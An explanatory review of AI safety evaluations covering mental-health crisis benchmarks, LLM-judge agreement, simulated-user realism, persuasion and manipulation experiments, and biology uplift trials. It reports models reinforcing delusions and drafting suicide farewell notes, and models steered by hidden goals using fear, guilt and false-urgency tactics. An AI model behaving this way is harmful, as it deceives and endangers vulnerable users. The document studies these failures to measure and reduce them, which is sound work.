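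Newer models handled obvious crises much better than their predecessors. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so these rates don't estimate how often this happens to real users. But every model faced the same simulated users, so the drop is good evidence of improvement.

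The remaining problems mostly arose when the user's situation looked like a practical task. Recent models still helped with a story about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user, and in a few cases they helped to write farewell notes. According to Fried and Mills, helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occurred in the same reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note. A judge that only checked for a hotline number would pass this reply, while a single safety grade would depend on how the judge weighed the two halves. Transluce avoided this problem by grading each behaviour separately.

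Transluce also compared how models behave in consumer apps and through the API, the interface that lets other programs send them text. Most evaluators use the API, whereas most consumers use an app, which may add its own instructions and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access for the comparison. Apart from banners that display crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. API tests therefore seem a reasonable guide to what these models write in the apps, at least on mental health. The comparison does not cover older models such as GPT-4o, because the companies had already removed them from their apps. The users who came to harm with those models may have seen different behaviour from what Transluce measured.

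The third large project, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, from October 2026, is much broader. It covers mental health along with learning, privacy, relationships, money and more. It has 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks, and each metric describes one behaviour and labels it desirable or undesirable. The researchers ran six conversations per metric with each of ten models, for a total of 48,540.

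The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. A model can be helpful and still do harm, for example by comforting a lonely user while also encouraging him to rely on it. The models differed more in how often they avoided undesirable behaviours (by up to 38.6 points) than in how often they showed desirable ones (by up to 15.9).

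These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as undesirable. Models did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. One reason may be that the benchmark favours guiding students towards their own solution over solving the task for them. A teacher would probably approve of this standard, but an adult who wants a spreadsheet formula might not. The project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, condenses the results into an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. A buyer has reason to be careful with the overall grade, because the rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each metric.

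### Checking the LLM judge

Nobody can read 50,000 conversations, so all of these results depend on the LLM judge's accuracy. To check it, evaluators have several experts independently grade a sample of transcripts using the judge's rubric. They compare the experts' grades with one another to see how much disagreement comes from the task itself, then compare the judge's grades with the experts'. The sample should exclude transcripts used to write or improve the judge's instructions, because the judge may grade those more accurately than new ones.

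Simple agreement can be misleading, because two graders who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each answer. In ImpactBench, the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the reviewed cases, and kappa was 0.667. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

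(0.833 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) ≈ 0.50

So chance alone would have produced about half of the maximum possible agreement, and the judge achieved two thirds of the rest. Chance agreement would be 50% if the judge and the experts each answered "yes" about half the time. In 600 hypothetical transcripts, they might both find the behaviour in 250, both find it absent in 250, and disagree about 100.

Suppose instead that the behaviour is rare, and that the judge and the experts each find it in only 60 of the 600 transcripts. They could still disagree about 100 transcripts and agree on 83.3%. But they would both find the behaviour in just 10, and the judge would miss 50 of the 60 cases that the experts found. Chance agreement would be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa would fall to about 0.07. Dangerous replies to people in crisis are now rare in the best models, so a judge could have high overall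 agreement with experts and still miss most of these replies. Evaluators should report kappa for each behaviour, along with the share of real cases that the judge missed and the share of its flags that were wrong.

Comparisons between judges and experts can also make the judge look better than it is when they use the experts' consensus, which has already removed many individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match than a single expert. Vowels and colleagues found that K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. They conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians were with one another. But suppose every item has two possible answers and each clinician independently gets it right with probability *p*. Two clinicians then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 89.4% if *p* is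 about 94.4%. On these simplified assumptions, the judge is about as good as one clinician.

That would still be impressive, and far cheaper than a clinician. But the average obscures harder questions. Clinicians agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was, and the judge matched their consensus 77.5% of the time.

AI graders can also err consistently in one direction. In the University of Southern California study, nine AI models graded the same answers as the human experts. The models systematically overrated the answers and overlooked safety concerns that the experts had identified. A larger sample would make the resulting estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. *HealthBench-Psych* used a panel of three judges from different companies, which guards against one judge's quirks but not against leniency that all three share.

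### Whether simulated users are realistic enough

Even a reliable judge can grade only the conversation it is given, and critics object that simulated users don't behave like real ones. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients got better results than real people, which is one reason to take the objection seriously.

*The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models play psychiatric patients and fill in standard questionnaires. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score, so differences in overall severity couldn't explain the results. Real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, among people with fairly high totals, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, while real respondents with the same totals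 did so only 47% to 62% of the time. Real people with depression often have some severe symptoms and lack others, but the models gave nearly every patient some degree of almost every symptom.

People were better than the models at imitating injured students. The study also used data on students who were told to fake an injury for money and then filled in a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the highest figure was 0.37.

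Simulated patients vary less than real people partly because their personas can contain very little information. A persona that specifies only one of four levels of severity carries at most two bits. Any other differences between the patients have to come from randomness in the model's answers, and models tend to repeat the same typical answer. A longer persona can help, but larger models, different prompts and published personas all still left the patients less varied than real people.

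In a crisis evaluation, this could make a model look safer than it is. A man planning suicide might still sleep well, go to work and make jokes. If every simulated user with suicidal thoughts is also exhausted, hopeless and unable to concentrate, the evaluator never learns whether the model would detect the risk in a case like his.

Evaluators and labs say that data from real conversations can make the simulations more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. According to Fried and Mills, the labs scanned a week of chats and sent Transluce patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce also checked its simulated users against data on real traffic, and it has published a dataset describing this use.

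*The Average Patient* provides some evidence for this answer. When a model was given a real person's symptom profile to put into words, simulated interviews recovered half to two thirds of the missing variation. The researchers could also use the profiles to test whether an AI interviewer could tell that a symptom was absent.

But evaluators need the labs to share data on which problems real users mention together. When the same study added random noise until the simulated patients were as varied as real ones, their combinations of symptoms became less realistic. A simulator could similarly match how often real users mention insomnia, alcohol and suicidal thoughts, but get wrong which users mention all three. Data on combinations is harder to anonymise because an unusual combination can identify someone.

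The existing checks also tend to be weakest for the most dangerous situations. Vowels and colleagues found that the messages of K-Bench's simulated patients overlapped substantially with those of real users. But none of the 50 real conversations in that comparison involved risk, because the original studies had not allowed people who presented a risk to continue. The result suggests that the simulated patients discuss ordinary worries realistically, but it doesn't show how realistic they are when suicidal.

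How realistic simulated users need to be depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. If a model writes a farewell note for a simulated user, it still wrote the note, and the only question is whether a real person might have sent similar messages. Comparing two versions of a model requires more realism, since one version might be better with typical patients and worse with unusual ones. Estimating how often a model fails real people requires the most, and simulated users alone can't support such an estimate yet.

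The labs could narrow this gap by giving a simulated user the first half of a real high-risk conversation, letting it continue, and comparing its messages with what the person actually wrote. They could compare message length, which symptoms came up together, and how quickly the person's mood improved. The labs already hold such conversations, so with suitable privacy protections they could run the comparison internally and publish only the results.

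## Experiments on whether a model can manipulate people

Testing whether a model can manipulate people requires human participants, because a simulated user has no beliefs to change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model changed many participants' beliefs and, less often, their actions. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on what the researchers compared the model with.

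Two other projects from 2026 suggest very different levels of danger. In one, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. In the other, a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks and hardly changed them.

### What counts as manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, so the attempt succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a type of manipulation. Coercion (restricting someone's options) and nudging (changing how the options are arranged) are separate concepts.

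Suppose a company uses a chatbot to sell a risky investment fund. If the chatbot is open about its purpose and describes the fund's gains and losses accurately, it is using rational persuasion. If it falsely says the offer closes tonight, it is manipulating the customer, even if the fund goes on to do well.

The false deadline causes what the researchers call process harm, because it interferes with the customer's judgment whether or not he buys. If he buys and loses his savings, he also suffers outcome harm. The EU AI Act mainly covers outcomes, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure both kinds of harm, partly because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release more reliably than its effects on the public.

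The researchers measure both kinds of harm indirectly. They judge process harm by the model's propensity to use certain manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by its efficacy in changing participants' beliefs or actions. Causing participants serious harm would be unethical, so the experiments use small, safe changes as stand-ins. The researchers call the outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons.

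### How the experiments worked

Participants in the policy experiments considered a question from their own country, such as whether police should use live facial recognition or whether India should replace farm subsidies with cash payments. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two dietary supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of which worked better but carried more risk of side effects.

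Everyone first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics to achieve it.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
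- Flip cards: the participant turned over cards with short written arguments and didn't talk to a model.

People in the first two groups exchanged at least five messages with the model. The cards were as one-sided as the model. For example, in the health experiments they showed three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A comparison with people who received no information would probably have made the model's influence look larger.

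Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus payment ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance they could ask to speak to an adviser and stake a further bonus on their chosen investment strategy, which could double or halve that bonus. In health they could ask to consult an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement.

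The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants could not leave the browser window to look up the groups. Because the experiments involved so much deception, an internal Google DeepMind ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised them. At the end, participants watched a video and read a text explaining what had really happened, and then had to take a quiz on it.

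The researchers scored changes in belief in two ways, depending on where participants started. For those who were neutral or already on the promoted side, a belief counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. For those on the other side, a belief counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. The second rule can be misleading for individuals, because it counts a move from 45 to 55 but not a larger move from 5 to 45.

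### How to read an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who didn't. Suppose that 30% of people sign a petition after talking to a model and 20% sign after reading cards. Then:

odds ratio = (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 1.71

But people who talked to the model were only 1.5 times as likely to sign (30% / 20%). The odds ratio is close to this ratio of rates when an outcome is rare, and the two move apart as it becomes common. If the shares were 90% and 60%, the odds ratio would be 6, but the ratio of rates would still be 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means the outcome was less common with the model than with the cards.

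The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts, followed by the odds ratio relative to the flip cards. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the flip cards.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39†) | 56% (1.46†) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83†) | 49% (2.10†) |
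| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25†) | 40% (1.34†) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53†) | 49% (4.76†) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05†) | 65% (3.44†) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38†) | 62% (1.52†) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73†) | 59% (1.04) |
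| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42†) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

### Differences between subjects and countries

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, as measured by odds ratio. The largest odds ratio, 4.76, means that people were about 2.9 times as likely to become surer of their investment choice (49% against 17%), not nearly five times as likely.

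The ranking also depends on how persuasive the cards were. With explicit steering, more participants had their beliefs strengthened in health than in finance (59% against 49%), but the health cards alone strengthened beliefs almost as often, so the model added little. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. A developer who saw only the odds ratios might conclude that health needs less attention, even though part of the difference came from the choice of cards.

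In the health condition with non-explicit steering, the model was less persuasive than the cards. Of the participants who talked to it, 50% had their beliefs strengthened, compared with 58% of those who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The researchers suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made the conversation dull. Participants in this condition rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, against 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Despite its safety training, the model still flipped the preferences of 55% of those who had started on the other side when its instructions told it to manipulate, compared with 41% without that instruction.

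Actions changed less than beliefs. The model had no clear effect on donations, payments for supplements or requests for an adviser, but it did get more people to sign petitions and to stake their bonus on an investment. The investment result is hard to interpret because it counts anyone who backed their final strategy, whether or not that strategy favoured the fund the model was promoting. Some people may simply have felt more confident after discussing their finances.

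Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to act in the policy and health experiments, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. British and American participants differed significantly from each other in only five of 12 comparisons. These tests combined people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards, so they show that the countries responded differently to the experiment as a whole. They can't establish whether the model was more manipulative in one country than in another. That would require comparing the model with the cards separately in each country.

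Other research also suggests that results carry over poorly from one setting to another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, ranging from negotiations to agentic tasks. They ranked the models in each environment by how often they manipulated, then compared the rankings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Six models are too few for any single correlation to be reliable, but an average this close to zero gives little reason to expect that the model that manipulates least in negotiations will also manipulate least in agentic tasks.

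### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts and chose eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating dangers or making them up
- othering and maligning, such as unfairly blaming an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception or memory
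- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An LLM judge checked every reply the model gave in the policy experiments for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies without it. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

The rates look low partly because they are per reply. If cues occurred independently, a five-reply conversation would have a 37% chance of containing at least one cue at the lower rate and an 84% chance at the higher one. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Still, the chance that a person who talked to the model without explicit steering would encounter a cue was considerably higher than 8.8%.

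Recognising these tactics is difficult. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts agreed more with the judge than with ordinary raters, but that agreement was still low, at 0.15 on a chance-corrected scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The difference between the two steering conditions is large enough to probably be real, but the exact rates are unreliable.

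The researchers also had the model talk to simulated participants, and cue rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without. They attribute this mainly to differences in how real and simulated people behave. They could also give the model more adversarial instructions when no human would read its replies, which could have contributed. When the model's only task was to help a simulated participant reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%. Much of the manipulation therefore seems to have come from giving the model a side to argue for, even without telling it to manipulate.

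Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably change more people's beliefs. In the policy experiments, explicit steering produced more than three times the rate of manipulative cues that non-explicit steering did, but beliefs strengthened in 56% of cases compared with 55%, and flipped in 49% compared with 46%. Neither difference was significant. Across all 12 outcomes in the table, explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering on only three: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulative tactics explain the differences in finance and health.

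Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. No cue was significantly linked to participants' actions. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because a participant was already resisting. An experiment that randomly assigned each tactic could separate these explanations. Without one, a developer can't use a low cue count as evidence that a model won't change people's minds.

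The cue count also doesn't capture whether the model was open about its goal. Rational persuasion requires that openness, but the model's goal was hidden in both steering conditions. By that standard, a conversation could be manipulative without containing any of the eight cues.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In three of the four experiments, a persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

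Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let many of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

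The AI won largely by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

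These findings show that the list of cues is incomplete. A false statistic about hospital waiting times misrepresents information, so it is manipulative if the model uses it deliberately to get around someone's reasoning. But it needn't appeal to fear or guilt, make a promise or fit any of the other cues. To catch this, evaluators would also have to check the facts in a sample of conversations. They should match the reply length and speed of the real product, since both can affect how persuasive the same model is.

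The fourth experiment compared the AI with professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Relative to the control conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the fundraising experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

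### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Researchers paid participants in these experiments to have a focused conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

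After the participants had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while all the other participants discussed an unrelated subject.

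The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a vote, hidden persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so hidden persuasion may not have changed any votes.

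One reason is that basic income seldom came up, even though the researchers had chosen it because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 40% of treated users still had not seen the chatbot mention basic income.

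The researchers estimated the effect on people who received the message by dividing the overall effect, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51, because being in the treatment group raised the chance of a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The result was about 0.07 standard deviations, assuming that the treatment changed opinions only through these conversations. This suggests that limited reach roughly halved the effect, and that the weakness of each message mattered more, since people who received one still moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation.

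In the conversations with hidden messages, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Many people had also seen the hidden messages days or weeks before the final survey, whereas the open conversation took place immediately before the final questions. Timing probably explains only part of the gap in effect. Among participants who had an opening for a conversation with a hidden message in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants' own behaviour determined who was in this group.

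Compared with the control group, users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could get a larger effect by making its chatbot argue more forcefully, but this would probably make the manipulation easier to detect and lose more users. Velez and colleagues gave the model only a restrained instruction, so a company that trained a model specifically to persuade, or fed it biased sources, might have a larger effect.

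### What one session predicts about months of use

A one-session experiment measures how a single persuasive conversation affects a person. To predict the effect over months, an evaluator also needs to know how often such conversations happen, how quickly their effects fade and whether the effects accumulate over repeated conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a large drop in the effect after several months, and Velez and colleagues also found that it fades. In a side experiment, their chatbot presented a favourable view of social media to people they had paid to discuss it. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 over three weeks. So a single conversation can have a lasting effect, but a measurement taken a minute afterwards greatly overstates it.

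There is less evidence about the effect of repeated persuasion. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third (an average of 1.87 compared with 0.78), but they were no more persuaded. However, both averages were low, most of the messages were brief, and nobody had a long, persuasive conversation every week.

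This matters most for people who ask chatbots for advice. A chatbot with a hidden political goal can pursue it only when politics comes up, but someone who asks where to invest his savings raises the relevant subject himself, and he may come back every month. The finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are closer to this situation than the basic income study, though they too covered only one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

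*Tailored to you* (2026) reports a longer study, in which 992 participants asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models adapted their answers to earlier conversations or to a survey that participants had filled in. People who used these personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information with AI. The study examined personalisation, not manipulation, and five days is short compared with the months over which someone might come to depend on a chatbot. A better test of manipulation would give the chatbot a hidden goal, have participants ask it for advice every day, measure their beliefs and spending for several months, and include a group whose chatbot had no hidden goal.

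### Whether to test before release

AI companies disagree about whether experiments like these belong in a release decision. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of severe risks in 2025 and holds that measures such as monitoring after release are the best way to address many manipulation risks. Its main example is influence operations, or coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. Google DeepMind has set a capability threshold for manipulation and tests its models before release. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than a non-AI baseline but not significantly better than earlier models.

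Influence operations support OpenAI's argument. The damage they do depends on how many accounts they control, whom they reach and whether social media companies remove them, and a developer can't observe any of this by watching one volunteer talk to one model. Akbulut and colleagues specifically exclude the use of models to write material for such campaigns, so Google DeepMind's experiments don't test OpenAI's main example. The eight-week study also supports OpenAI's argument, because it found a large gap between what a model can do in a persuasive conversation and what it achieves in ordinary use. Results also differ so much between subjects and countries that a good result in a few experiments is weak evidence of what will happen in the other situations in which people use the model.

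Google DeepMind can reply that monitoring has a more basic weakness, because chat logs show what a model wrote but not what the user would have believed without it. Researchers can find that out through an experiment with random assignment, and if they run it before release, the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. Monitoring also requires access to the conversations, which the developer may not have once other people can download the model and run it themselves.

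Earlier test results may not apply to a new model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes tests of whether models would try to persuade people to do things such as commit a crime. GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. These tests measure propensity, which a developer can easily check before every release. Experiments with people are slower, but King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was publishing all the materials needed to repeat its experiments. King also cautioned that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

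OpenAI claims that "many" manipulation risks suit monitoring better than pre-release experiments. That is probably right about influence operations, but the argument is much weaker for a chatbot that gives someone financial or medical advice, because the harm can come from a single conversation, which is what a pre-release experiment measures best. Since OpenAI doesn't claim that monitoring is better for every manipulation risk, it could test for manipulation in such advice without abandoning its position.

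Neither approach protects users well from a developer that wants to manipulate them, since the developer controls the tests and the monitoring. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers. Outsiders could therefore send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden change in the views it promotes. This would work less well if the chatbot tried to persuade only selected users, so they would need accounts that resemble a wide range of real people.

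## Trials of how much a model helps people cause harm

Participants in an uplift trial stand in for attackers, whereas those in the manipulation experiments stood in for a model's possible victims. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups a safe task that resembles part of a dangerous one, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so researchers can attribute a difference between them to the model if it is larger than chance would likely produce.

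Most published trials concern biology or cybersecurity. Their results range from no detectable benefit to a fourfold gain in accuracy, even among trials of models from the same generation.

### The case for testing people and models together

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a measurement framework by researchers at MIT, criticises the three most common kinds of safety test. Benchmark scores tend to rise with general ability, so a lab can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. In annotation, people grade a model's outputs rather than use them. For example, Google asked experts whether its models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about CBRN weapons. This doesn't show what a reader could do with the answers. Red teamers usually stop once the model produces something harmful, and they rarely compare the result with what the same person could do with a search engine.

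These are good reasons not to treat the other tests as measures of uplift, but those tests can still make a trial unnecessary. Developers can use a benchmark to check in an afternoon whether a model fails basic biology questions, and a model that does is unlikely to help anyone much in a laboratory.

The framework calls for at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools but no AI, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It then defines two ratios:

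uplift = (people with AI) / (people alone)

synergy = (people with AI) / (people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher)

Suppose people succeed 20% of the time alone and 50% with a model, while the model alone succeeds 60% of the time. Uplift is 2.5 (50/20), but synergy is 0.83 (50/60). The model helps these people succeed much more often, but they would do even better if they let it work alone.

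The uplift ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Under the framework, this counts as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial, one lucky participant with the model could trigger it. A ratio of 2.5 on a grading scale doesn't mean that 2.5 times as many people would succeed. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw results and their uncertainty intervals alongside the ratio.

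### Choices that affect the result

Trials with novices help to estimate how many more people could attempt an attack, while trials with experts test whether someone who is already capable could get further. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon required biology participants in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* to have taken at least one relevant college course, but excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience for a trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a model with restricted access. None of these groups is a sample of real attackers.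 According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos, a truly representative sample is probably impossible.

The control group's tools determine what a trial measures. Hong's control group could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but the researchers blocked all AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, so the trial measured the contribution of AI as a whole. A lab with a new model may also want to know how much that model adds to the ones people already have, so Anthropic included a group that used its earlier model Opus 4.6. But a lab that only compared each model with the last could miss a large increase made up of small steps. Anthropic guards against this by defining uplift relative to the tools available in 2023.

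A short trial can make uplift look too small, because people may not learn to use the model well, or too large, because the control group may not have time to find the information elsewhere. Hong's participants had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices solved biology problems on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

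Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic used a version of its model with the safeguards removed. Such trials estimate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. Trials with the safeguards on come closer to measuring what the public can do. In a cybersecurity trial by the research organisation RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), half the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. But 89.6% of participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards. If a trial without safeguards added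 a third group that used the same model with its safeguards on, it would show how much the safeguards reduce uplift.

### Results in biology

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Trial | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 77 novices with models, 76 without | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
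| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of problems on a computer | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with models (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans for all four CBRN domains | 527 non-experts | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Anthropic | Written virology protocol | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | Average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6; no interval in the text |

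Novices in the first two trials had access to many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but the results were very different, partly because the tasks differed. Zhang's problems included many multiple-choice questions, and the models alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so a participant could do well by copying the model's answer. In Hong's laboratory, participants had to do the physical work of keeping cells alive and free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

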